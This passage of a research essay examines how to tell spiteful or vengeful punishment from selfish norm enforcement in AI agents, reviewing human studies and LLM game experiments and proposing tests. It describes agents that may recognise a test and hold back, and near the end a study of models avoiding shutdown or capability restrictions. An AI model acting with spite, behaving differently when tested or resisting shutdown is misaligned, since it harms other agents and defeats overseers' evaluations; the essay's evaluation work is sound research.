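The computer's choices matter here because each franc spent on punishment takes two from the trustee, which narrows the gap between punisher and trustee if the trustee is ahead. Someone who dislikes being behind might punish for that reason alone. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) addressed this problem by varying whether a sanction could narrow the gap. Herrmann and colleagues cite their work, among others, for the view that people punish free riders because they feel exploited and because free riding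 breaks a norm of fairness.

### Sending a message

Crockett and colleagues' punishers also spent more when the trustee would learn about the fine, especially if the trustee had returned nothing. A wish to harm wrongdoers therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the punishment either. The extra spending could be meant to deter future unfairness, but Crockett and colleagues point out that it could also be meant to hurt the trustee's feelings as well as earnings.

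Suppose someone would spend 2 francs on a hidden fine and 3 on an open one. They are willing to spend 2 francs on harm that can't change anyone's behaviour, and they add a third when the fine also sends the trustee a message. Under the motive definition, the open fine is mostly conflict but may be partly enforcement. Classifying the third franc would require knowing whether the punisher wanted the trustee to learn from the fine or to suffer.

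People who punish may not report their motives accurately. In Crockett and colleagues' study, participants rated deterrence at 3.06 out of 5 as a motive and retribution at only 1.75. Those who said they cared about deterrence spent more on open fines relative to hidden ones. But what people said about retribution had almost no relation to how much they spent on it. They may not have understood their own motives, or they may not have wanted to admit them.

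Other research suggests that punishment satisfies the punisher if the wrongdoer responds to its message, according to the title of a 2014 paper by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer. *What Does Revenge Want?* (McCullough, 2015) cites that paper and argues that the goal of revenge is deterrence. McCullough hopes that understanding this will help people design institutions that satisfy the urge for revenge in some other way.

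Hidden punishment doesn't necessarily refute McCullough, since people may have evolved a desire for revenge because it deterred others, and may still act on that desire when revenge can't deter anyone. Under the motive definition, a hidden fine would be conflict whether or not McCullough is right.

### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Crockett and colleagues found that punishers were less likely to act, and spent less, when the trustee had cheated the bystander than when the trustee had cheated them. The evidence for retribution was also weaker when the bystander was the victim. Punishers were more likely to impose a hidden fine for an unfair return to the bystander than for a fair one, but the difference in how much they spent just missed statistical significance.

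Krasnow and co-authors (2016) suggest that even third-party punishers may be acting on their own behalf, to enforce how others treat them. When participants had no information about how a person would treat them, they punished that person for mistreating someone else. They inferred that they could expect similar treatment, and this inference predicted how they punished. When they did know how the person would treat them, that drove their punishment instead.

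*Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) takes the opposite side, as its title indicates, and describes a long-running disagreement over whether such punishment comes from self-interest or moral commitment.

Laboratory experiments may also make it too easy to punish on behalf of others. Fudenberg and Pathak's participants earned about $23 on average, and each token was worth 3 cents, so they gave up 3 cents to take 9 from a stranger. In Crockett and colleagues' experiment, punishers could spend as little as a tenth of a franc, and the trustee could not retaliate. Someone who confronts a thief or reports a violent neighbour may face much larger losses, including retaliation by a person who knows where they live.

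## How to tell enforcement from spite in an agent's play

Suppose B plays the running example with no fixed end and a δ of 0.9. It cooperates until A defects, pays 1 to take 4 from A, and then resumes cooperating. A selfish enforcer would play this way because the fine protects cooperation that is worth 18 to it. A vengeful agent with an α above 1/4 would make the same moves, but would find the fine worth imposing even if A never cooperated again.

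Watching for longer doesn't help if enforcers and vengeful agents both fine every lone defection (a defection against a player who cooperated). After a thousand fines, an observer has no more reason to suspect vengefulness than at the start. If the threat of a fine works so well that A never defects, there are no fines to observe. A generally spiteful B may reveal its spite by fining A for cooperating, but if it expects A to fine back, it has a reason to wait until A can't.

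*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists telling enforcement from spite among the problems that researchers must solve before they can reduce spite in AI systems. Developers want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so they need to know what would count as strong evidence of spite. Taylor also points out that researchers must distinguish punitiveness from norm enforcement and deterrence, which are desirable. To do that, a tester has to put the agent in situations where these motives lead to different choices.

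### Taking away the reasons to enforce

A tester can remove an enforcer's reason to punish in several ways without changing what A did.

The simplest test is to end the game. A selfish B then has no reason to fine A, but a vengeful B still does. If both players know from the start which round is the last, selfish players have no reason to cooperate in it, and cooperation unravels back to the first round, as deterrence did in the chain-store game. The tester can avoid this by waiting until A has defected, then telling B that there will be no more rounds before B decides whether to pay the fee.

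A second method is to keep the fine secret, as Crockett and colleagues did with their trustees. But if other players are watching, hiding the fine from A isn't enough, because it may still be meant to deter them from doing the same. Raihani and Bshary call this general deterrence, and distinguish it from special deterrence, which is meant to stop the offender from reoffending.

*The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* tries to measure both. Children could spend coins to reduce the payoff of another player, who had distributed some resources. They spent an average of 4.55 coins in a control condition, 5.10 when the punishment was hidden, 6.18 when it was private and 6.38 when it was public. The study uses the increase from control to hidden as a measure of retribution, the increase from hidden to private as a measure of special deterrence, and the increase from hidden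 to public as a measure of general deterrence. Most of the spending also occurred in the control condition, so without that condition a tester would have greatly overestimated the children's wish for retribution.

The tester can also make it impossible for A to change. Suppose A chose to defect, but a fixed script now controls its remaining moves, and B knows this. An enforcer has no reason to fine A, because a fine can't change those moves. A must have made the original choice itself, because if the script had been playing all along, a vengeful B might see nobody to blame and hold back, and the tester would mistake B for an enforcer.

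In another case, A has already complied. The fee wasn't available when A defected. In the next round, A makes amends by cooperating while B defects, so that each has 5 from the two rounds, and the tester then commits A to cooperating for the rest of the game. This tests whether B would still do the harm if A's cooperation were guaranteed, which is the question from the formal work on intention. When the fee becomes available again, an enforcer won't pay it, but a vengeful B may still want to, unless it thinks A has made up for the defection.

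The last of these methods gives B a harmless alternative. B can pay 1 for the usual fine, or 0.9 for a lock that stops A from defecting again and takes nothing from it. If both protect cooperation equally well, an enforcer buys the lock because it is cheaper. A vengeful B values A's loss from the fine at 4α, so it pays the extra 0.1 for the fine whenever α is above 1/40. The last-round test detects vengefulness only when α is above 1/4, so the lock test can detect much weaker spite. It also doesn't depend on B believing that the game is about to end, but B must believe that the lock works, and there should be no onlookers whom only a fine would deter.

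### Changing the price of harm

A tester can also let B choose how much to take from A, and vary how much B gives up per unit taken. A gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so a fine slightly above 2 is enough to deter A. An enforcer takes about that much whether it gives up 1/4 or 1/10 per unit. A vengeful B with an α of 1/5 takes the same amount when it has to give up 1/4 per unit, since revenge alone isn't worth that much to it. When it gives up only 1/10, it takes as much as the tester allows.

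In the last round, the price B will pay to punish A shows how strong its spite is. If B pays 1 to take 4 but refuses to pay 1 to take 2, its α is between 1/4 and 1/2. If B fines A whatever the price, it is probably following a rule. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found something close to this in four language models, which tended to punish any unequal split and gave less weight to the price than people did.

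### A fine that leaves the gap alone

B might also pay the fee because it dislikes being behind. After a lone defection leaves A with 5 and B with 0, the usual fine narrows the gap from 5 to 2. If B instead pays 1 to take only 1, A has 4 and B has −1, so the gap is still 5. An agent that cares only about its own payoff and the gap has no reason to impose this fine.

Experimenters have used the same idea with people. *Compensate a little, but punish a lot* describes a study that changed the rate from $4 removed per $1 spent to $1 per $1, partly to rule out dislike of inequality. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* compares a 3-for-1 rate with a 1-for-1 rate. In that experiment, a random draw set each participant's rate only after everyone had decided how much to contribute, so the rate couldn't influence how much free riding there was to punish. A tester using the running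 example needs the same precaution, because A would have a reason to defect if it knew in advance that the rate was 1-for-1. It would still end up with 4 after the fine, compared with 3 for cooperating.

The 1-for-1 fine can fail to detect vengefulness because each unit of harm costs B four times as much. In the last round, a vengeful B pays for the fine only if α is above 1. With an α of 1/2, B refuses, just as an agent that dislikes inequality would. Paying for a 1-for-1 fine is therefore good evidence that B has a motive beyond narrowing the gap, but refusing doesn't show that B isn't vengeful. *Compensate a little, but punish a lot* treats the 1-for-1 rate as a way to rule out spite as well, citing earlier research in which spiteful behaviour disappeared at such a rate.

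A tester can avoid this problem by giving B an extra 5 at the start of the round. A's defection then leaves both players with 5, so there is no gap for the usual fine to narrow, and B gives up the same amount as before to harm A. A vengeful B with an α above 1/4 still imposes the fine.

Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, used a similar design with people. The victim of a theft always lost the same amount, but the thief could end up with less than the victim, the same amount or more. Victims punished only when the thief ended up with more. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, objects that earlier experiments of this kind had confounds, and finds that people respond mainly to the costs someone inflicts and secondarily to inequality. Because the human evidence is divided,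 it would be risky to assume that an AI agent trained on human behaviour has one of these motives and not the other.

### What each kind of agent would do

The table applies these tests to five kinds of agent. The enforcer is selfish. The generally spiteful agent has an α of 1/2 towards everyone, and the vengeful agent has the same α towards anyone who defected on it while it cooperated. The inequality-averse agent loses 1/2 for every unit by which A is ahead of it. The habitual rule-follower fines every lone defection. Unless the table lists a different sacrifice, B gives up 1 to take 4 from A.

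| Does B fine A? | Enforcer | Generally spiteful | Vengeful | Inequality-averse | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended game, A defected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last round, A defected | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody will learn of the fine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A can't change its later moves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A has made amends and will cooperate | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
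| B could buy the lock for 0.9 instead | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last round, but B started with 5 extra | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Last round, 1-for-1 fine | No | Only if α > 1 | Only if α > 1 | No | Yes |
| Last round, fee of 3 instead of 1 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Last round, A cooperated | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Identifying a vengeful agent takes more than one row. Such an agent fines a defector in the last round even when it isn't behind, but it leaves cooperators alone and stops fining when the fee gets too high.

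Several rows make the same predictions, which is useful because the tests can fail for different reasons. For example, if an agent fines A in the last round but not in secret, it may not have believed the game was over. Taylor recommends comparing different measures of the same property in this way and, where they disagree, checking which one better predicts the system's behavior in new settings.

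An enforcer that has bound itself to punish every defection will look like the rule-follower in most of the table. The lock may help tell them apart, because an agent that chose its commitments sensibly would have allowed for a cheaper measure that works just as well, while an agent that fines out of habit would ignore it.

### How much one fine reveals

Real agents make mistakes, so a single choice can only make one explanation more likely than another. Suppose enforcers fine a defector in a known last round 5% of the time, and vengeful agents do so 90% of the time. A vengeful agent is then 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely to fine as an enforcer is, so by Bayes' rule, seeing a fine multiplies the odds that the agent is vengeful rather than an enforcer by 18.

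If one agent in ten is vengeful and the rest are enforcers, the odds that a given agent is vengeful start at 1 to 9. One fine raises them to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so the probability goes from 10% to 67%. If the agent doesn't fine, the probability falls to about 1%.

A second last-round fine would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the probability to 97%, but only if an enforcer's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that 5% of enforcers have misread the rules and impose a fine every time. Any enforcer that fined once will then fine again, so the second fine provides no further evidence of vengefulness. The tester would learn more from a different test.

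The evidence is much weaker if some agents doubt that the round is the last. Suppose some enforcers don't believe the announcement and fine 90% of the time, as they might in an ordinary round. The vengeful agents still fine at that same rate.

| Enforcers who doubt the announcement | Chance that an enforcer fines | Odds multiplied by | Probability of vengefulness after a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 18 | 67% |
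| 10% | 13.5% | 6.7 | 43% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.1 | 31% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.9 | 17% |
| All | 90% | 1 | 10% |

Even a small doubt that the game is over can make the fine worthwhile for an enforcer. If the game continues, the fine protects cooperation worth 18, so a selfish B gains by paying 1 whenever it thinks the chance of continuing is above 1/18, or about 6%. (This 18 is unrelated to the 18 in the odds.) Simply telling B that the game is over may not bring its estimate below that threshold.

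Some agents may also ignore the announcement. The models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they ignored which round they were in and didn't defect in the last one. If such a model fined someone in the last round, the fine would be no more informative than one in the middle of the game. By contrast, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent that contributed nothing in the last round because no later cooperation or punishment was possible. Both papers used models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so a tester can't tell from a model's family whether it will notice the end of the game. A tester can check this by running a few separate games and announcing the last round before the agent chooses its own move. If the agent cooperates as much as usual, its last-round fines are weak evidence.

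### When every attack counts as aggression

A tester who only counts costly attacks will mostly catch enforcers if most agents are enforcers. Suppose there are 80 enforcers and 20 vengeful agents, and each fines a defector 90% of the time in an open-ended game. A tester who treats every fine as aggression will flag 72 enforcers and 18 vengeful agents, and will be wrong about four out of five of them. If enforcers fine only 5% of the time in a round that everyone believes is the last, while vengeful agents still fine 90% of the time, the same rule will flag 4 enforcers and 18 vengeful agents.

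*neuralFOMO* (2025), which looks for envy-like preferences in language models, may mistake enforcement for spite. In one example, Qwen-3-30B starts by cooperating, sees its opponent make an aggressive move, and then gives up four points to reduce the opponent's score. The paper calls this "spite-driven". That may be right, but an enforcer who expected to meet the opponent again could have made the same move. The case for spite would be stronger if the model still gave up the four points when the opponent had no moves left.

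Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, use a less crude measure than a count of attacks. They describe someone who has broken an agreement or harmed another person without justification, and ask a model to choose a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment. This allows for useful punishment, but it still measures punitiveness rather than motive. A vengeful agent could choose the proportionate option and enjoy inflicting it. An enforcer who catches only a few cheats might need the harsh option, because each punishment also has to make up for the cheating that went unpunished.

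### Why AI agents are hard to test

All of these tests assume that the agent understands the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku playing the Prisoner's Dilemma in Vietnamese with the payoffs scaled down to a tenth. The model seems to have misread the units and tried to maximize its penalties. An agent like this might pay the fee because it mistook the loss of 1 for a gain. A quiz like the one Crockett and colleagues gave their punishers could rule out such misunderstandings. Including a choice with an obvious answer, such as whether to pay 1 for nothing, would also help.

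A language model may also imitate people. Raihani and Bshary cite several studies in which people punished more in the last round than in earlier ones. A model that learned from records of human play might do the same without caring whether A loses anything. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports that model agents punished 16% less when their decisions were private, and attributes the difference to concern for reputation. But the researchers built these agents to reproduce human behaviour, so the agents could have been copying how people act when nobody is watching. In the same study, agents without individual personas punished every time, so the apparent motive may depend as much on the persona as on the model.

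Copying can do as much harm as spite, but unlike a preference in Taylor's sense, it may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. A tester should therefore disguise the game. For example, A and B could be programs that share a computer's memory, and instead of paying a fee to fine A, B could give up some of its own speed to slow A down. If an agent fines defectors in the textbook version but doesn't slow them down in this one, it is probably repeating something it learned about the textbook version.

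Small changes in wording can also change the result. In *Outraged AI*, Liu and colleagues found that models punished more when the experimenters asked them to report their emotions during the task. A tester who asks an agent how it feels about A's defection may therefore cause the fine the test was meant to observe.

The scenario may also describe a different game from the one the tester intended. Chan and colleagues asked crowdworkers and a language model to write everyday versions of several games and to judge whether they had the right structure. In the worst case, the judges accepted 85% of the faulty versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A scenario about two neighbours is a poor last-round test even with a statement that they will never deal with each other again, because an agent could reasonably doubt it.

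The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that agents may behave differently in a test they recognise. Announcing that the game has ended just after a defection is unusual enough to make an agent suspicious. Suppose half of the vengeful agents recognise the test and hold back, so that vengeful agents fine 45% of the time instead of 90%. A fine is still strong evidence of vengefulness, but it multiplies the odds by 9 instead of 18. The absence of a fine becomes much weaker evidence against vengefulness, lowering the probability from 10% to about 6% instead of 1%.

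The reason an agent gives for a choice may not be what caused it. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, an agent running on Mistral's Mixtral model explained that it wouldn't punish anyone because this might start a cycle of retaliation. A tester can check such an explanation by making retaliation impossible. If the agent still never punishes, fear of retaliation probably wasn't the main reason. People's accounts of their motives can be unreliable too, as they were among the punishers Crockett and colleagues studied.

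Using a second model to judge the motive has its own problems. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked models why a doctor had reported a colleague's fraud. The models attributed less desire to harm the colleague to the doctor than people did. Wu and Shi then examined the internal activity of one model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, and found no sign that it represented malice internally but left it out of its answers. Its answers did, however, attribute more duty and concern for others than its internal activity suggested.

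In a similar scenario with open-ended answers, people mentioned a whistleblower's wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, and Gemma did so in at most 1%. When the scenario gave the whistleblower a grudge, Gemma mentioned this motive in 55% to 93% of answers. A model that reads game transcripts might therefore overlook spite unless the transcript suggests a reason for it. However, these results concern human characters in stories, and a model may judge other AI agents differently.

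### Testing one property at a time

Partly because of these problems, the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends studying individual properties of agents instead of scoring their overall performance in games. It argues that we can learn little about real situations from simple games, and that in complex games it is hard to distinguish uncooperative agents from agents that reason badly. An agent might cooperate because it isn't competent enough to pursue its own goals, which would give false reassurance about how a more capable version would behave.

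Under this approach, researchers study how a property affects interactions between agents, and separately measure how strongly a given agent has it. They can measure one property with many tasks, which makes it easier to see whether the result depends on the wording or on the agent's reasoning ability. Some of these tasks may also be harder for the agent to recognise as tests.

A tester who scored only the game would give a perfect score to two vengeful agents who cooperate because each fears the other's fine. Giving them a choice between the fine and the lock could reveal what they would do after a defection.

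But a measure of vengefulness doesn't show how an agent will get on with others. If the same two agents play for many rounds and one defects by accident, the other will fine it. The fined agent may see this as a wrong and fine back, which could start a feud. Even two enforcers with low scores can keep punishing each other without any spite if they have different ideas of fairness, as the two delivery companies did.

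The Foundation acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and that earlier results could become obsolete if researchers define a property badly or miss an important one. It therefore still considers simulating whole games useful for testing predictions. For example, a tester who has measured two agents as vengeful might predict that they will cooperate until the first mistake and then feud. The tester could run the game, force one of them to defect in round 10, and count the fines that follow. If there is only one fine and both go back to cooperating, the tester has failed to measure something that affects how these agents treat each other.

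## How AI agents punish in experiments

Most experiments that let AI agents give up some of their own payoff to harm each other measure how often the agents do it and what happens to cooperation. Few remove an agent's reasons to enforce cooperation, so they usually provide more evidence about behaviour than about motive.

### Fining the generous

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Agents played the same ten-round, four-player game as the students in Herrmann and colleagues' study. In some games, they could assign each of the other players up to 10 punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the player punished.

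The "slope" columns in the table show how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means generous players received more punishment. The last column is the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next.

| Parameters | Final contribution without fines | With fines | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Correlation |
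|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

An agent that wants larger contributions should punish the players who contribute least, which would make the slope of punishment against contribution negative. Only the largest model did this throughout. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low contributors. This pattern was strongest in round 1, when players had no earlier fines to retaliate for.

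The other motives don't explain the punishment of generous players any better. The player who contributes most to the pot earns least before fines, so an agent that disliked being behind would have no reason to punish that player. A generally spiteful agent would have no reason to prefer generous targets either, since each punishment point takes 3 tokens from whoever receives it.

The study takes the near-zero correlations as a sign that the agents don't retaliate, but I don't think they are much evidence about revenge. The prompt that asked agents for their punishments listed only the current round's contributions, not earlier fines or the number of rounds left, and an agent can't avenge a fine it doesn't know about. An agent that punished to enforce cooperation would have had a similar problem, because it couldn't tell whether there would be a later round to influence.

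The contribution prompts printed in the study don't mention fines either. If agents in the punishment games saw the same prompts, they chose their contributions without knowing that a low one might bring a fine. This could explain why the largest model's contributions didn't rise even though free riding was apparently slightly unprofitable. A player gained 0.6 by keeping a token, but if the slope counts punishment points, keeping one also brought an average of 0.25 extra points, which reduced the player's payoff by 0.75.

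The study also changed the name of the fine without changing its effects. Agents with 7 billion parameters contributed 16.03 tokens in the final round when the prompt called it a "fee" and 12.57 when it called it a "punishment". Agents with 14 billion parameters contributed less with "fee" (7.73) than with "punishment" (10.70). The slopes also changed substantially with the wording, so the study presents the targeting of generous players as a result that still needs replication. Answers the software couldn't read were counted as no punishment, so the true amounts of punishment may be higher.

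The models that fined generous players may have just written larger numbers next to larger contributions, without anything we would call a motive. An easy way to check would be to change the prompt to list how many tokens each player kept instead of how many it contributed.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In the experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a sanctioning group, whose members could reward and punish one another, and a group without this option, and then contributed to its group's pot. Members of the sanctioning group had 20 further tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from them.

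In the human experiment that the design follows, people used punishment more than reward, at a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Every model preferred rewards. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a ratio of 0.06. It nearly always joined the sanctioning group and contributed 18.71 tokens, slightly more than the human average of 18.3. *Corrupted by Reasoning* cites the models' preference for rewards as a reason to doubt whether they understand deterrence.

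The payoffs suggest that the Llama agents punished quite a lot despite their low ratio. With no fines, average contributions of 18.71 would have left each agent with 20 + 0.6 × 18.71 + 20, or about 51.2 tokens a round. The Llama agents averaged 46.8. Rewards can't account for the difference, because they only move tokens from one agent to another. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens, so the 4.4-token gap works out to about 1.1 punishments per agent per round.

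| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Implied punishments per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 | Almost none |

The Llama agents' ratio of punishments to rewards was only 0.06 because they gave so many rewards. At that ratio, 1.1 punishments imply about 18 rewards, so each agent was giving away nearly all of its 20 tokens every round. Cooperation gained each agent about 11 tokens a round, and fines destroyed about two fifths of that gain. These estimates are rough because each model played only five times and the Llama agents' payoffs varied a good deal.

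Models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less. Agents running on o1-mini chose the sanctioning group only 28% of the time, and 69% of their contributions were 5 tokens or less. One explained that it could earn most by contributing nothing to a group that had no way to enforce cooperation. A selfish agent would reason this way, and would also have little interest in paying to punish anyone.

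Joining the sanctioning group doesn't show that an agent wants to punish, since it might only want rewards. One Llama agent wrote that a large contribution might influence how others rewarded and punished. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the agents' explanations into categories. Agents whose groups became more cooperative were 38 percentage points more likely to mention controlling the game than agents whose groups fell apart. If those explanations are accurate, the cooperative agents were using sanctions as a means to an end.

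The experimenters gave the players new labels every round, so an agent couldn't take revenge on a particular player for something that player did in an earlier round. It could still punish someone for a low contribution in the current round, and both an enforcer and a vengeful agent would do that.

### Punishing with no next round

A selfish enforcer has no reason to punish in a game that lasts a single round. Li and Shirado (2025) ran several such games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, with 100 trials for each model. In one game, the model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with it, and in another, a player who had failed to cooperate with someone else. The table compares ordinary models with versions that reason at length before responding.

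| Model | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 79% | 100% |

All six models sometimes punished, and four did so in most trials of both games. If they understood that there would be no second round, they weren't punishing for their own later benefit. They might have been following a rule that cheats deserve a fine, or aiming to make the cheat lose.

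GPT-4o punished far more often as a bystander than as a victim, whereas people in Crockett and colleagues' experiment punished less when someone else was the victim. GPT-4o's choices fit Taylor's narrow definition of vengefulness poorly, but they fit the Center on Long-Term Risk's broader one better, since it also covers wrongs done to others. They would also fit a model that responds to the bystander's role as if asked to judge what is fair. The two games describe different situations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

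Li and Shirado treat punishment as a contribution to enforcing cooperative norms, and conclude that reasoning makes models less willing to contribute. This conclusion fits o1, which cooperated less than GPT-4o and also punished less. It fits R1 less well, because R1 never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma but always punished as a bystander. Reasoning also made Claude 3.7 Sonnet punish less as a victim but more as a bystander.

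We might expect R1's combination of choices from a generally spiteful agent, which gains by defecting and enjoys the other player's loss, or from a model that works out the most profitable move in one game and applies a rule about unfairness in the other. To tell these apart, a tester would need to know how often R1 pays to fine a player who has cooperated.

The reasoning models also differed in the ultimatum game. The minimum offer R1 would accept was about 22% of the money on average, compared with 10% for V3, while o1's minimum was about 7%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive offer, so o1 was closest to purely selfish behavior and R1 was furthest from it.

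### Retaliation that pays for itself

In many games, an agent can earn more by hurting a cheat. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents running on Google's Gemini Pro in one such game, where two agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, selfish agents each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

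In one game, an agent bid 0.1 and its opponent bid 0.2, so the agent earned 0.57 and got the smaller share. The agent decided to bid 0.1 again, explaining that the opponent would probably lower its bid to match. If the opponent had stayed at 0.2, a bid of about 0.43 would have earned the agent 0.94. The agent passed up this profitable retaliation in the hope of earning 0.9 in later rounds.

A bid of 0.43 hurts the opponent, but a selfish agent would make it anyway, so a tester would have to look for a higher bid. Such a bid would show that the agent was giving up something to do more harm, though it might still be trying to deter the opponent.

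To describe how the agents react over time, Yao and colleagues fitted a model in which each agent maximises

own payoff + θ × others' payoffs − (γ/2) × squared differences between its move and theirs.

θ is the weight the agent puts on the others' payoffs, and γ measures how strongly it tries to match their moves. In tests where an opponent departed from the cooperative level, θ fell almost to zero at once, while γ rose with the size of the departure. When the opponent corrected itself, γ fell again. The model sets γ to zero in the last round because the agents wrote in their reasoning that a penalty would have no future use.

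An agent that stops punishing when there is no future to influence looks like an enforcer. But this model couldn't have identified a vengeful agent, because its formula for θ never goes below zero. An agent that wanted a cheat to suffer would have a negative θ after a betrayal, which corresponds to a positive α in the earlier model of spite. The lowest θ the formula could give such an agent is zero, which would mean that it no longer cares about the cheat's payoff.

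One of the prompts explained how both agents could gain from low bids, and told the agent to bid high in the next round to punish an opponent that exploited it. An agent that retaliated may therefore only have been following instructions. An agent that just copied its opponent's last move would also seem to punish and forgive, even though it intended neither.

### Who still cooperates in the last round

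Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared how 25 models behave as a game approaches a known end. The comparison covers 7,668 ten-round games, many of them versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt stated the current round and the total number of rounds. The table gives the share of games in which each of four models cooperated.

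| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso suggests that models like Claude Opus 4.6 value cooperation for itself, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperates as long as it might benefit in the future. This resembles the difference between a vengeful agent, which values the harm itself, and an enforcer, which values what the harm achieves. However, these results are about cooperation, so they don't show whether a model wants to harm others. An agent could value cooperation for its own sake and also want cheats to suffer, or cooperate only for gain and have no wish to harm anyone.

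Affonso acknowledges that Claude might just not be applying backward induction to cooperation, in which case it would treat round 10 like any other round. The study's main Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the running example, and these help a little here. Let w be the weight an agent gives to the other player's payoff. In the last round, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates only if w is at least 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so a w of 1/4 is enough. An agent with a fixed w that cooperates with cooperators in the last round should therefore also cooperate with defectors.

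Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the other had defected, so fixed goodwill towards everyone is a poor explanation of its behaviour. Its goodwill might depend on how the other player behaves, as in Levine's model, or it might be playing something like tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. If either is true, the 57% in round 10 partly reflects how many of its opponents were still cooperating. The strongest models in the study played only against programs with fixed strategies, some of which defect in every round.

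Affonso also sorts the models by how they respond to a defection. Google's Gemini 3 models are "grudge-holders", because they cooperated less than 3% of the time in the round after one. The label suggests grim trigger, but tit-for-tat never cooperates straight after a defection either. The two strategies differ when the other player defects once and then goes back to cooperating, which this measure doesn't isolate. (GPT-4.1, at 1.5%, also meets Affonso's threshold for a grudge-holder, but the results classify it as a more forgiving type.)

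Defecting against a defector isn't a sacrifice, so Affonso's figures can show which models stop cooperating after a defection, but not which would accept a loss to make the defector worse off.

The study also gives reason for caution in generalising from one game to another. Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous contributor in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's games. It cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which ordinary enforcement or revenge would not explain.

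### When announcing the end changes little

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a final round to test a different motive, whether models avoid threats to themselves only so they can keep scoring points. A model could choose to earn 1, 2 or 3 points, but choosing 3 brought a consequence it might avoid, such as a shutdown or a restriction on its abilities. The researchers varied the severity of the consequence from 0 to 10, then repeated the test, telling the model that this was the final round. A model that had avoided 3 only to protect its future score should then have stopped avoiding it.

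Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the 3 less often than before. Mikaelson and colleagues take both results as evidence against a purely instrumental motive. They find partial support for such a motive in GPT-5, whose aversion to restrictions on its abilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round.

The evidence from GPT-5 is weaker than it looks. The measured effect of severity shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, while the number of answers at each level of severity fell from 50 to 10. With 10 answers per level, even an effect of −0.20 would probably have just missed statistical significance.

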